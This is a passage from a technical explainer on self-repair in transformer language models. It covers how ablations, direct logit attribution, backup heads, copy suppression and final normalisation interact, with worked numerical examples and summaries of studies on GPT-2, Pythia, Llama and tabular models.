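Rushing and Nanda don't give an average for the share of the loss that is repaired. They say their plots immediately falsify a claim such as "the direct effects of all late layer heads are self-repaired by 70%". This doesn't contradict the 70% reported by McGrath and colleagues, because that figure is for whole layers on factual prompts and is measured on the model's top-ranked token instead of the actual next token.

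We also can't infer how much each head is repaired from how much its layer is repaired. Suppose a layer has two active heads, one contributing 1.5 to the correct token's logit and the other −0.5, so the layer contributes 1.0. Later components offset 80% of the first head's contribution and none of the second's. If these responses are additive, ablating the layer makes the later components contribute 1.2 more. The layer's total effect is then 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the layer looks overcorrected even though neither head is.

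### Keeping the top 2% of tokens

A head's large direct contributions fall on few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda also averaged the repair over only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct contribution was highest. This gives each head its own set of 20,000 tokens out of 1 million.

The filter can change which side of the diagonal a head falls on. Suppose a head has D = 2.0 and T = 0.8 on 2% of tokens. On the other 98%, D = 0 but T = 0.05, because a later component uses the head's output.

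| Tokens in the average | D | T | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.04 | 0.065 | Above the diagonal |
| Top 2% by D | 2.0 | 0.8 | Below the diagonal |

Both rows are correct. Over all text, the head helps mainly through other components. On the tokens where it writes strongly toward the answer, later components make up for 60% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda wanted to study how a model compensates when a head's main direct role is removed, so filtering for those tokens suits their purpose.

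Selecting tokens by D is fair in one respect, because D comes from the clean run and doesn't depend on how the model responds to the ablation. If we instead chose the tokens with the most repair, we would find repair in almost any head with noisy measurements.

But the selected tokens aren't typical. When a head strongly supports the correct token, other components probably do too, as Rushing and Nanda point out in their discussion of normalisation. The correct token then has a high logit, which gives the final normalisation more to amplify after the ablation. More heads may also be able to do the same job. The repair could therefore be higher on these tokens than on tokens where the head contributes moderately.

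The top 2% also leaves out the tokens on which a head lowers the correct logit. For a head such as L10H7 in GPT-2 small, which mostly lowers the logit of the name it attends to, the filter would keep only the exceptions to its usual behavior. A fixed percentage also doesn't guarantee a large contribution. One head's top 2% might average 2.0 logits and another's 0.1, so 0.08 logits of repair would make up 4% of the first head's loss and 80% of the second's.

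### The same head on different tokens

Even averages over the top 2% hide how much repair varies between tokens. In Rushing and Nanda's token-by-token plots for Pythia-410M, L22H11 and L20H6 both look repaired on average, but their points scatter widely. Later components restore part of the loss on some tokens and almost none on others. On still other tokens, they restore more than the head contributed, so the model does better without the head.

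Repair can vary widely between tokens even when it averages 60%. If a head contributes 1.0 on each of three tokens and the losses after ablation are 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, the average loss is 0.4, but the model compensates for none of the loss on the first token, 60% on the second and 120% on the third.

The other two heads, L23H1 and L20H14, show no clear relation between D and T. Rushing and Nanda suspect that repair is nearly complete for L20H14, which would explain the lack of a clear relation there, as the arithmetic for layer 23 showed. They chose all four heads by hand, so the plots show that such patterns exist but not how common they are.

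Some of the scatter may also come from the choice of replacement text. If T varies as much across replacement texts for the same token as across tokens, the plot is weak evidence of differences between tokens.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a related objection to the conclusion that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They gave true and false statements to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons account for just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They changed these neurons' values in steps, from those on one statement toward those on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and measured how later components responded.

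Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, most of them neurons, and the response was close to a straight line for 68. Lines fitted at three step sizes predicted the response at two sizes in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. They argue that ordinary ablations look erratic because each one changes the signal by a different amount. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting the 3 to zero moves it by 1.5 times the difference between the two activations. If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9, setting the 2.1 to zero moves it by 10.5 times the difference. Even a later component with a perfectly regular response would react very differently in the two cases.

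This could well explain part of the scatter, but probably not all of it. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so individual pairs may still fall far from them. Their task also has one clear contrast, true against false, while tokens in ordinary text have no matched counterparts. Rushing and Nanda's points scatter even among tokens with similar direct contributions, so the amount of direct support that the ablation removes can't be the only thing that varies.

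### Why percentages of repair are unstable

The share of a head's direct contribution that the rest of the model makes good, 1 − T/D, is unstable when D is close to zero. If an unrelated influence raises T by $e$, the share falls by $e/D$. An $e$ of 0.1 lowers the share by 5 percentage points when D is 2.0 and by 1,000 points when D is 0.01. Since most of a head's direct contributions are close to zero, tokens with D near zero dominate an average of the share over ordinary text.

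In the following invented example, later components repair 60% of the loss on the first two tokens. They repair none of the loss on the other two, where the head has a small indirect effect of 0.1.

| Token | D | T | Share made good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −1,000% |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 500% |

The four percentages average −95%, which isn't representative of any of the tokens. The last two rows have the same indirect effect, but their shares have opposite signs because their values of D do.

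To get usable percentages for the effect of normalisation, Rushing and Nanda kept only the top 2% of tokens and capped each token's percentage, setting values below zero to 0% and values above 100% to 100%. They warn that the result gives a direction more than a precise figure. Capping removes the extreme values but adds a bias. If a head has tiny direct contributions and no repair, random errors in T will put about half of its percentages above 100% and half below zero, so the average after capping would be about 50%.

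Averaging D and T before dividing gives a better summary, because tokens with a small D then have little influence. In the table, the mean of D is 0.75 and the mean of T is 0.35, so the share is 54%. This ratio also fails if positive and negative contributions cancel and the mean of D is close to zero, so it helps to report D and T in logits next to the percentage.

### Newer and larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* uses this ratio of means to compare six Pythia models on 2,000 prompts from the names task. The experiment removes groups of heads that attend to the correct name and support it directly. It sets their outputs to zero, starting with the largest contributor, until the removed direct contribution is about the same in every model. In some models this required weakening the last head instead of removing it. D and T here refer to the logit difference between the two names:

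| Model | D of the removed heads | T | Share made good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

On average, the three smaller models do slightly better without the heads, while the two largest recover only about a third of the loss.

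The share of the loss that a model makes up for also depends on how much we remove. In a separate comparison on other prompts, removing the ten strongest heads took away 1.3 to 3.7 logits, depending on the model. Pythia-410M then made up for about 80% of the loss instead of more than 100%, which suggests that its capacity to compensate is limited. Pythia-12B made up for about 29%.

Rounding the heads' weights to 4 bits, a milder kind of damage often used to make models cheaper to run, gave a similar trend. The rounding reduced the heads' direct contributions, and Pythia-410M made good 45% of this reduction while Pythia-12B made good only 9%, with some variation in between. In the OPT family, the share fell from 59% at 125 million parameters to 2% at 6.7 billion. But removing the heads outright still led to substantial repair in both of those OPT models, so the trend with size is less clear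 outside Pythia.

These figures don't establish a general rule about large models, because all of the prompts follow the templates of one task and there is only one training run for each model size. The share is also a net figure. If the heads in a larger model do more to help later components, removing them causes extra indirect losses, and the share falls even if the repair is just as strong. Size alone doesn't determine the share either, since McGrath and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model restored about 70% on factual prompts, more than twice the share for Pythia-6.9B here.

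Other recent papers study this compensation without measuring the share restored for single heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers of GPT-2 small together, which changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them along with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects, so single ablations understate what these heads do as a group. Gong and colleagues also tested whether their method finds backup heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, but not how much of a direct contribution those models restore.

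*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) examines the heads of 15 newer models, including Gemma 4 12B, and reports that direct logit attribution and ablation converge on its own test prompts. That is reassuring for anyone who ranks heads by direct contribution, but it needn't mean there is little repair. If later components made up for exactly 70% of every head's lost contribution, D and T would still correlate perfectly and rank the heads identically.

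The evidence that later components partly make up for the loss of many single heads on ordinary text therefore still comes from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B models that Rushing and Nanda studied, which date from 2019 to 2023. Newer models plausibly behave similarly, since this repair is widespread across the three families, but the Pythia results are a good reason not to assume that any particular percentage carries over.

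## Finding what compensates for an ablated head

A point below the diagonal shows that later components made up for part of a head's contribution, but not which ones. To find them, we can apply direct logit attribution to both the clean run and the ablated run and compare the results component by component. Rushing and Nanda divide up the repair in this way:

1. Run the model normally. Store every component's output at the position of the prediction, along with the final normalisation scale σ, and calculate the direct contributions.
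2. Ablate the head, run the model again and store the same quantities.
3. Calculate the direct contributions in the ablated run, still dividing by the clean scale σ.
4. Subtract each component's clean contribution from its ablated one.
5. Add up these changes, including the ablated head's own, and subtract the sum from the actual change in the logit. The remainder, N, is the effect of the final normalisation.

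The repair is then

$$(D - D') - T = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta D_h + \sum_{\text{later MLP layers}} \Delta D_m + N.$$

Here is an invented example:

| Component | Clean run | Ablated run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Later head X | 0.1 | 0.45 | +0.35 |
| Later head Y | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Later MLP layer | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Everything else | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
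| Sum | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

If the clean scale is 1.02 times the ablated one, the model's actual logit after the ablation is 4.59, so N is 0.09. The total effect is 0.41, and the repair is 0.35 + 0.2 − 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.59.

Using the ablated run's own scale in step 3 would make every contribution 2% larger. The 4.1 from "everything else" would seem to rise to 4.18, although none of those components changed its output.

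N is a remainder, so any mistake in the other terms ends up in it. If the code leaves out a component, for example, that component's change will look like an effect of the normalisation. We can check for this by calculating N directly as the ablated logit, without its constant term, times (1 − σ′/σ). In the example, 4.59 × (1 − 1/1.02) is also 0.09. As a second check, earlier heads and other heads in the same layer should show no change.

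The changes are easy to see on a plot with each head's clean contribution on the x-axis and its contribution after the ablation on the y-axis. The diagonal of this plot marks equal contributions in the two runs and is unrelated to the line T = D. Heads that didn't respond to the ablation lie on the diagonal, and heads that contribute to the repair lie above it. Heads X and Y, at (0.1, 0.45) and (−0.5, −0.3), are both above it. But head X now supports the token more, while head Y opposes it less, and this difference can indicate different mechanisms.

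Like direct logit attribution in a single run, the comparison attributes an effect to whichever component wrote to the output last. Suppose a head after the ablated one responds by steering head X's attention toward the right answer. The responding head's direct contribution might not change, and the comparison would attribute the whole repair to head X. To test whether a component contributes to the repair, we can repeat the ablation while holding that component's output at its clean value. If the logit falls further, the component's response was helping, directly or indirectly.

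### Removing a name mover from GPT-2 small

The TransformerLens tutorial makes this comparison for L9H9, the strongest name mover in GPT-2 small. It replaces the head's output with zeros at the final token of its eight prompts. L9H9 directly contributes 2.99 to the mean logit difference of 3.55, so without any compensation the difference should fall to 0.57. It falls only to 2.92. (The tutorial's text gives 2.99 for the difference after the ablation, but the printed output shows that this is the head's direct contribution.)

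The total effect is therefore 0.63, and L9H9 lies at (2.99, 0.63), far below the diagonal. Later components made good about 2.35, or 79% of the loss. Two heads account for most of this:

- L10H7, which lowers the correct name's logit relative to the wrong name's in the clean run, does so much less after the ablation. This adds about 1.0 to the logit difference.
- L10H10 supports the correct name more strongly, which adds about 0.8.

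The clean scale is on average 1.042 times the ablated one. Applying the formula for N to the mean difference gives about 0.12, or 5% of the repair. That leaves roughly 0.4 for all the other heads and the MLP layers together.

The tutorial uses a simpler argument to rule out the normalisation as the main cause. Rescaling multiplies every head's contribution by the same factor, so it can't explain large changes in only a few heads. It would also move L10H7 in the wrong direction, because enlarging a negative contribution makes it more negative.

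The tutorial plots ablated contributions on the horizontal axis and clean ones on the vertical axis, so heads that help compensate for the ablated head fall below the diagonal. It also uses the ablated run's scale for the ablated contributions, which puts even unaffected heads slightly off the diagonal.

### Backup heads

L10H10 is one of eight heads on Wang and colleagues' final list of backup name movers. They found these heads by ablating the name movers and looking for other heads that then did the same job.

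Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads' combined direct contribution to the logit difference rose gradually as they removed more name movers, from 0.57 with none removed to 1.68 with all three removed. Despite their name, the backups were already contributing before the ablation.

To test whether this response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again while holding the eight backups at their clean outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This confirms that the backups do part of the repair, but the drop is only about half of the 1.11 rise in their direct contribution. Other components may have compensated for the frozen backups. For example, a later head that suppresses the correct name would have less to suppress.

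Gong and colleagues also developed a way to find backups without knowing the right answer. They ablate each head once with the name movers in place and once without them, then rank the heads by how much more the second ablation changes the model's predictions. A randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time. When heads are ranked by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model, this figure is 60.3%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

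The simpler method of comparing direct contributions before and after the ablation does even better, at 97.1%. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups in much the same way, which makes this result less impressive. The method's main disadvantage is that it needs a known right and wrong answer.

The backups also respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. When they removed these sets instead, their method ranked backups above other heads only about 40% of the time. If the backups were reacting to damage in general, both kinds of removal should have produced similar results.

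The results are weaker outside this well-studied case. Gong and colleagues tested 12 sets of removed heads, covering four kinds of head. For each set, they compared their ranking of the remaining heads with the extra loss from holding each one at its clean output. The two measures agreed more often than not in 11 of the 12 sets, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method is therefore useful for suggesting candidates, but we still need to test each candidate by freezing it.

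A head can be on the list of backups for GPT-2 small without adjusting to the loss of every name mover. According to TransformerLens, Wang and colleagues added L9H0 to the list in a later version of their paper. L9H0 is in the same layer as the name movers L9H6 and L9H9, so its output can't respond to their removal.

### Copy suppression

L10H7 contributes to the repair by suppressing repeated words less. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this suppression with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

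They examined the head's weights to see what it writes when it attends to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They then ablated everything the head does except copy suppression. On general web text, this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, as measured by the change in the model's predictions. The figure is 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss at each token, so the explanation is good but incomplete.

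Copy suppression is a form of erasure, and it produces self-repair automatically. In the names task, L10H7 suppresses "Mary" because the name movers have written toward "Mary". Without them, it has much less to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to L10H7 with the name movers' output on sentences about other people, L10H7 attended almost equally to the two names. The same happened with L11H10, the other head in GPT-2 small that strongly suppresses names.

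McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 39% of self-repair in this task. To get this figure, they ablated the name movers and calculated

$$\frac{\Delta D_{\text{L10H7}} + \Delta D_{\text{L11H10}}}{\sum_{\text{later components}} \Delta D_i}.$$

The 39% is therefore the two heads' combined share of what later components restored, not of what the ablation removed. If the name movers had contributed 3.0 and later components had restored 2.0, these two heads would have restored 0.78, which is 39% of the amount restored but only 26% of the amount removed. The amount restored is also a net figure, so components that became less helpful lower it and make every other component's share larger.

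The backup heads respond in the opposite way:

| | Suppressing heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| When the name movers write toward "Mary" | Attend more to "Mary" and lower its logit | Attend less to "Mary" |
| After the ablation | Attend less to "Mary" and suppress it less | Attend more to "Mary" and copy it more |

McDougall and colleagues found evidence for this in the weights. They calculated how strongly a later head would attend to each of the 141 single-token names after a name mover in layer 9 had copied one of them. For L10H7 and L11H10, the copied name typically ranked first. For L10H10, it ranked 136th or 138th, depending on the name mover, and for L11H2, another backup, it ranked last.

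When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the signal that points along "Mary"'s unembedding direction, most backups' contributions hardly changed. This suggests that most backups don't leave the name alone because they detect that the model is already predicting "Mary". They must be responding to something else that the name movers write, and it isn't clear what. Even L10H7 depends only partly on the unembedding direction.

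*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports a similar result for Pythia-410M. One experiment left the heads that retrieve the correct name in place but removed their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads then suppressed less, as expected if they respond to that contribution. The backup heads had become more helpful when the retrieval heads were fully ablated, but in this experiment they hardly changed or became slightly less helpful.

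This kind of repair is limited because a head that lowers a logit by 0.5 can add at most 0.5 by stopping. In the same model, removing ten retrieval heads one by one shrank the suppression until almost none was left. Any further repair has to come from components that start supporting the answer.

A suppressing head can also compensate for the loss of another. When McDougall and colleagues ablated L10H7, L11H10 often suppressed the token that L10H7 would have suppressed, because that token was still unsuppressed. This would put L10H7 between the diagonal and the horizontal axis, on the side where D is negative.

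Applying the 39% to larger models would be a mistake. McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress copying in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but the heads' direct contributions were much smaller than in GPT-2 small. On the names task, these models had no clear division between heads that support the right name and heads that oppose it.

### Erasure by MLP neurons

MLP layers can also counteract what earlier heads have written. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer that strongly supported the answer, many later MLP layers that had been opposing the answer opposed it less. Most later attention layers hardly changed, apart from the one that took over the ablated layer's role.

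To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M, a head just before the final MLP layer, and kept the 2% of tokens on which that layer restored the most. For each token, they picked the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually contributed negatively in the clean run and less negatively after the ablation, although the layer as a whole nearly always supported the correct token. An MLP layer can therefore contain erasing neurons even if its total contribution is positive.

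Choosing tokens by the amount of repair guarantees that some neurons will look important. In a fairer test, Rushing and Nanda chose tokens by the ablated head's direct contribution. They tested one head in each of four models. For L30H8 in Llama-7B, on more than 40% of these tokens, the neuron that helped most compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct contribution, a large share for one of 11,008 neurons.

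The result still needs some caution, because the largest of 11,008 changes will be positive even if the changes are mostly noise. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons change by small but noticeable amounts, many of which cancel out. The top neurons can therefore contribute more to the repair than the whole layer does. It would help to compare the largest rises in contribution with the largest falls. If the falls were as large, attributing the repair to the few neurons at the top would be misleading.

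The neurons that help most also differ between prompts, so averaging over many texts could hide the ones that matter in each text. On the tokens where later components compensated most for ablating L10H11, no neuron was among the ten most helpful more than 16% of the time. This makes sense if each neuron suppresses a particular group of related words. Not all of the helpful neurons are erasing neurons. In the Llama-7B test, only the top neuron typically had a negative contribution in the clean run.

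Even a neuron with a negative contribution isn't necessarily erasing anything, since it could be lowering the correct token's logit in response to something else in the text.

### Erasure between heads

In GELU-4L, the four-layer model mentioned earlier, head L0H2 writes to the residual stream in layer 0, and six heads in layer 2 remove most of what it wrote.

Researchers measured how much of L0H2's output remained in the stream after each layer. On 300 texts, the typical ratio was close to 1 until layer 2's six attention heads and close to 0 after them. Together, those heads wrote about −0.9 times L0H2's output. When the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the values those heads read, most of the removal stopped. The removal therefore depends on L0H2 and isn't a coincidence of two opposite outputs.

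Direct contributions are misleading here. After the prompt "I went to university at Michigan", the model gives "State" a higher probability than "University" as the next word. L0H2 makes a large direct contribution to this difference. But the contribution is almost the same when the head receives unrelated text, so it can hardly depend on anything the head computes about Michigan. The researchers chose this prompt and three others to illustrate the problem, so these examples don't show how often it occurs.

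The six heads' direct contributions also tend to be opposite in sign to L0H2's. Over about 30,000 token positions, their combined contribution had a correlation of only −0.16 with L0H2's, though these heads also do other things. The correlation was −0.72 for the part of their output that came from L0H2.

The position of such a head on a plot of T against D depends on the ablation. Zero ablation removes the head's output, which also stops the erasure, so T is small and the head looks repaired. Resample ablation replaces the output with one that makes nearly the same direct contribution, which the later heads should remove in the same way. T would again be close to zero, but because the ablation changed almost nothing. Plotting D − D′ instead of D separates the two cases.

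### How the final normalisation compensates

Even if no later component responds, the final normalisation can make good part of a loss. The effect is easiest to derive for a head with nothing after it except the normalisation and the unembedding. Let $x$ be the clean final stream and $\Delta c$ the change in the head's output. Leaving out the constant term, the ablated logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{w_y \cdot (x + \Delta c)}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(\frac{w_y \cdot x}{\sigma} + \frac{w_y \cdot \Delta c}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta D).$$

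Subtracting the clean logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula, in which they write S for σ:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta D.$$

In the earlier example, with a logit of 10, a scale ratio of 1.02 and a change in direct contribution of −0.5, the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. The first term doesn't depend on how much the head contributed, so with the same scale ratio, removing a head that contributed less than about 0.2 would raise the logit. If the clean logit were negative, a smaller scale would make it more negative and add to the fall.

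The compensation requires the stream to become shorter when we ablate the head. If we replace an output $c$ with zeros, the squared length of the stream changes from $|x|^2$ to

$$|x - c|^2 = |x|^2 - 2\,x \cdot c + |c|^2.$$

The stream becomes shorter if $2\,x \cdot c$ is greater than $|c|^2$, which happens when the head's output is aligned enough with the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda expect this on tokens where the head and other components all support the right answer.

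Suppose the stream has length 20, the head's output has length 4, and their dot product is 24. Zero ablation shortens the stream to about 19.2, a scale ratio of 1.04. If we instead replace the output with an unrelated one of the same length, at right angles to the rest of the stream, the new length is about 19.6 and the ratio is 1.02. This restores some of the lost length, but it doesn't restore any of the head's support for the prediction.

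Rushing and Nanda observed this difference for L11H2 in Pythia-160M. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most, the scale shrank 90.7% of the time under resample ablation, 98.8% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when that head had been contributing positively to that logit.

Pythia's last-layer heads make a good test because attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so only the final normalisation can respond when a head is removed. In GPT-2, the last MLP layer comes after the last heads and could also respond.

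For heads in other layers, Rushing and Nanda calculated the normalisation's effect as the remainder in the decomposition. They estimate that the normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers of several models. To get this figure, they divided N by D on each head's top 2% of tokens, capping the percentages as described earlier.

The 30% is therefore a share of the direct contribution, although Rushing and Nanda elsewhere describe it as a share of self-repair. If D is 1.0, the total repair is 0.6 and N is 0.3, the normalisation makes up for 30% of the direct contribution but accounts for half of the repair. Limiting the percentages also makes the average ambiguous. It would be 30% if every token were at 30%, but also if three tokens in ten were above 100% and the rest were below zero. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that the second reading is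 partly right, because N is often larger than D.

In other experiments, the normalisation contributes less. It accounts for about 5% of the repair in the TransformerLens example, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute no more than 4.5% of the responses they checked in their true-or-false task to it. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scales at their clean values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their gain in importance.

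These results don't necessarily conflict with the 30%. Rescaling changes the difference between two answers' logits much less than it changes a single large logit, so rescaling should matter more on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda measured its effect.

### Whether backups switch on

The word "backup" suggests a component that waits until another one fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components in their experiments respond in the same way all the time, and that an ablation only makes the response visible. Their formula for a later component's contribution is

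$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where λ is the strength of the signal from the earlier neurons. It is 1 in the clean run, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of the 68 components with a reliable slope, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal.

A counterweight can look like either an erasing component or a backup. Suppose γ is −0.5. If "own" is 0.3, the contribution is −0.2 in the clean run and 0.3 once the signal is gone, so the component looks like an eraser. If "own" is 0.5, the contribution rises from zero to 0.5. The component then seems to switch on like a backup, because its own support for the answer and its opposition to the signal happened to cancel in the clean run.

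If a component really switched on, its contribution would stay constant until the signal fell below a threshold, then rise. The nearly linear responses described earlier are evidence against such a threshold, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit equally well.

They also tested the names task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the formula, and all seven were counterweights. This agrees with the gradual response that Gong and colleagues saw when they removed more and more name movers. But most of the evidence comes from one task with two possible answers, and Ahmad and colleagues had selected components that write toward words such as "true" and "false", so some backup heads may work differently.

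The formula describes how components respond, but not why training produced them.

### Why models compensate at all

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout or its variants that skip whole layers, so compensation doesn't require either. Dropout may still strengthen the effect in models that use it.

Training could also reward robustness without dropout. A name mover will sometimes attend to the wrong word, and a later head that corrects for this would improve the model's predictions on ordinary text. Ablating the name mover would then trigger the same correction. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that the backups respond specifically to the name movers, but none of the experiments above tests it directly. One test would be to find texts on which the name movers fail without ablation and see whether the backups contribute more there.

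Rushing and Nanda discuss a related explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a guess at the next token, and many layers act to reduce its remaining error. Several heads might be able to copy a name, and the first one to do so also writes a signal that the name has been copied. If we ablate that head, the signal is missing and a later head copies the name.

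They offer several pieces of evidence for this:

- Backup heads copy names on other texts even when no one has ablated anything.
- When the backups receive the stream that the name movers normally read, they start copying names.
- Some heads respond to their own output. Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 medium to the head's own input, and its direct contribution fell.

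The last result shows that a head can respond to a sign that its function has already been performed. But Rushing and Nanda also found heads whose contribution increased when they received their own output, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The hypothesis also doesn't seem to apply to previous-token and induction heads, which later components don't appear to replace. It may describe only functions that several layers can perform.

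Compensation could instead be a side effect of putting the model into an unnatural state. The final normalisation is the clearest case, because it rescales the stream whether or not this helps. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was intentional, but this effect made them more cautious. They suspect that other cases of self-repair may be equally uninteresting.

However, unnatural states can't be the whole explanation. Ahmad and colleagues found the compensating responses while keeping the earlier neurons within the range of values they have on real statements. The name movers' backups also responded much more to the loss of the name movers than to other ablations that disturbed the model equally.

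Copy suppression suggests a different kind of side effect, in which the compensating component is useful in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 small is slightly overconfident and that removing L10H7's direct contribution makes it more overconfident, as expected of a head that restrains predictions.

(One sentence in the appendix describes the removal as making the model underconfident instead, which contradicts the paper's measurements for each head.) If L10H7 exists to restrain overconfident predictions, it will also restrain them less whenever we ablate the heads that produce them. This explanation doesn't require training to have prepared the model for an ablation. The same reasoning could apply to erasing neurons and counterweights. It works less well for backup heads such as L10H10, because we don't yet know which signal from the name movers holds them back,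 or what use that signal has in the intact model.

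## Checking the reading and deciding which heads matter

Most heads lie close to the origin of the plot, with a small direct contribution and a small total effect. Many of them probably do nothing for the prediction. But a head also lands near the origin if it supplies something useful that another head supplies as well.

Suppose heads F and G each write a signal at the final position that marks the subject of the sentence as plural. A later MLP layer adds 0.9 to the correct verb's logit if at least one copy of the signal is present. Head H writes nothing that later components use. None of the three heads writes toward the verb itself, so D is zero for all of them.

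| Heads ablated | Copies of the signal left | T |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 0 |
| H | 2 | 0 |
| F and H | 1 | 0 |
| F and G | 0 | 0.9 |

Single ablations put all three heads at the origin. Ablating them in pairs shows that F and G matter and gives no sign that H does. We can express this as an interaction:

$$T_{FG} - T_F - T_G.$$

The interaction is 0.9 for F and G, and zero for F and H. A positive value means each head matters more once the other is removed. The value is negative if two heads have an effect only in combination, because removing either one already eliminates their entire joint effect.

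F and G are redundant, which is different from self-repair. In self-repair, a later component's contribution changes to compensate for the ablated head. When we ablate F, the MLP layer still contributes 0.9, so no later component is compensating. The interaction can be positive in both cases, so we also need D to tell them apart. F and G lie at the origin, whereas a strongly repaired head has a large D and lies near the horizontal axis.

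Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs and about 487,000 groups of three. It takes fewer tests to keep one suspected head ablated while ablating each of the other 143 in turn, or to start with heads that have similar attention patterns. Testing pairs can also miss redundancy, because if three heads write the same signal, ablating any two of them changes nothing.

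### Redundant layers in tabular models

Tabular foundation models are transformers that receive a table of labelled rows, such as patients with their diagnoses, and predict the labels for a second, unlabelled table. An August 2026 study plotted total against direct effects for whole layers of four such models, with one point for each layer on each of 15 datasets. Every dataset had two possible labels. The study used resample ablation and measured both effects on the logit difference between the right label and the wrong one.

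If these models repaired themselves as much as the language model that McGrath and colleagues studied, most points would lie below the diagonal. Very few did. The study then classed each point as redundant, repaired or neither:

| Model | Neither | Repaired | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| Mitra | 54% | 2% | 44% |
| TabICL | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| LimiX-2M | 73% | 11% | 16% |

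The study defines a redundant layer as one with almost no direct or total effect, and a repaired layer as one with a clear direct effect but almost no total effect. The percentages therefore depend on the cut-offs for "almost no" effect. A layer whose loss is only half repaired may fit neither definition. This matters because more than half of the points in three of the four models are in the "neither" column.

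"Redundant" is also a stronger word than these measurements support. A layer with no measurable effect could duplicate another layer's work, like head G, or do nothing useful, like head H. We can't distinguish these cases by ablating one layer at a time. The study acknowledges having no explanation for why so many total effects are close to zero.

For each layer, the study also fitted a line that predicts the compensation from the direct effect. In three models, even the best layer's line explained almost none of the variance. In TabICL, the best line explained 58%, with a slope of −0.41. The meaning of the negative slope is unclear because the study defines compensation as T − D in the main text but reverses the sign in a footnote. As the direct effect grew, later layers would offset more of the loss under the first definition but add to it under the second. The lack of points below the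 diagonal favours the second interpretation.

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, had earlier concluded that self-repair is common in tabular models. They skipped one layer at a time in six models and used separately trained decoders to turn the stream after each remaining layer into predictions. When they skipped a middle or late layer, performance often dropped at the next layer and then recovered, and they interpreted this recovery as self-repair. The damage from skipping the first layer usually remained.

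The August study objects that this experiment measures only total effects, so it can't separate self-repair from redundancy. Balef and colleagues note that the final prediction alone couldn't tell the two apart, so they also measured performance at intermediate layers.

However, accuracy can drop and then recover without any layer responding to the change. Suppose layers 5 and 6 each add 1.0 to the right label's lead, the other layers add nothing, and any positive lead gives the right prediction. If we skip layer 5, the lead is zero at that point, so the model can only guess. Layer 6 then adds 1.0, just as it does in the intact model, and accuracy recovers completely. Measured in logits, D and T are both 1.0 for layer 5, which puts it on the diagonal.

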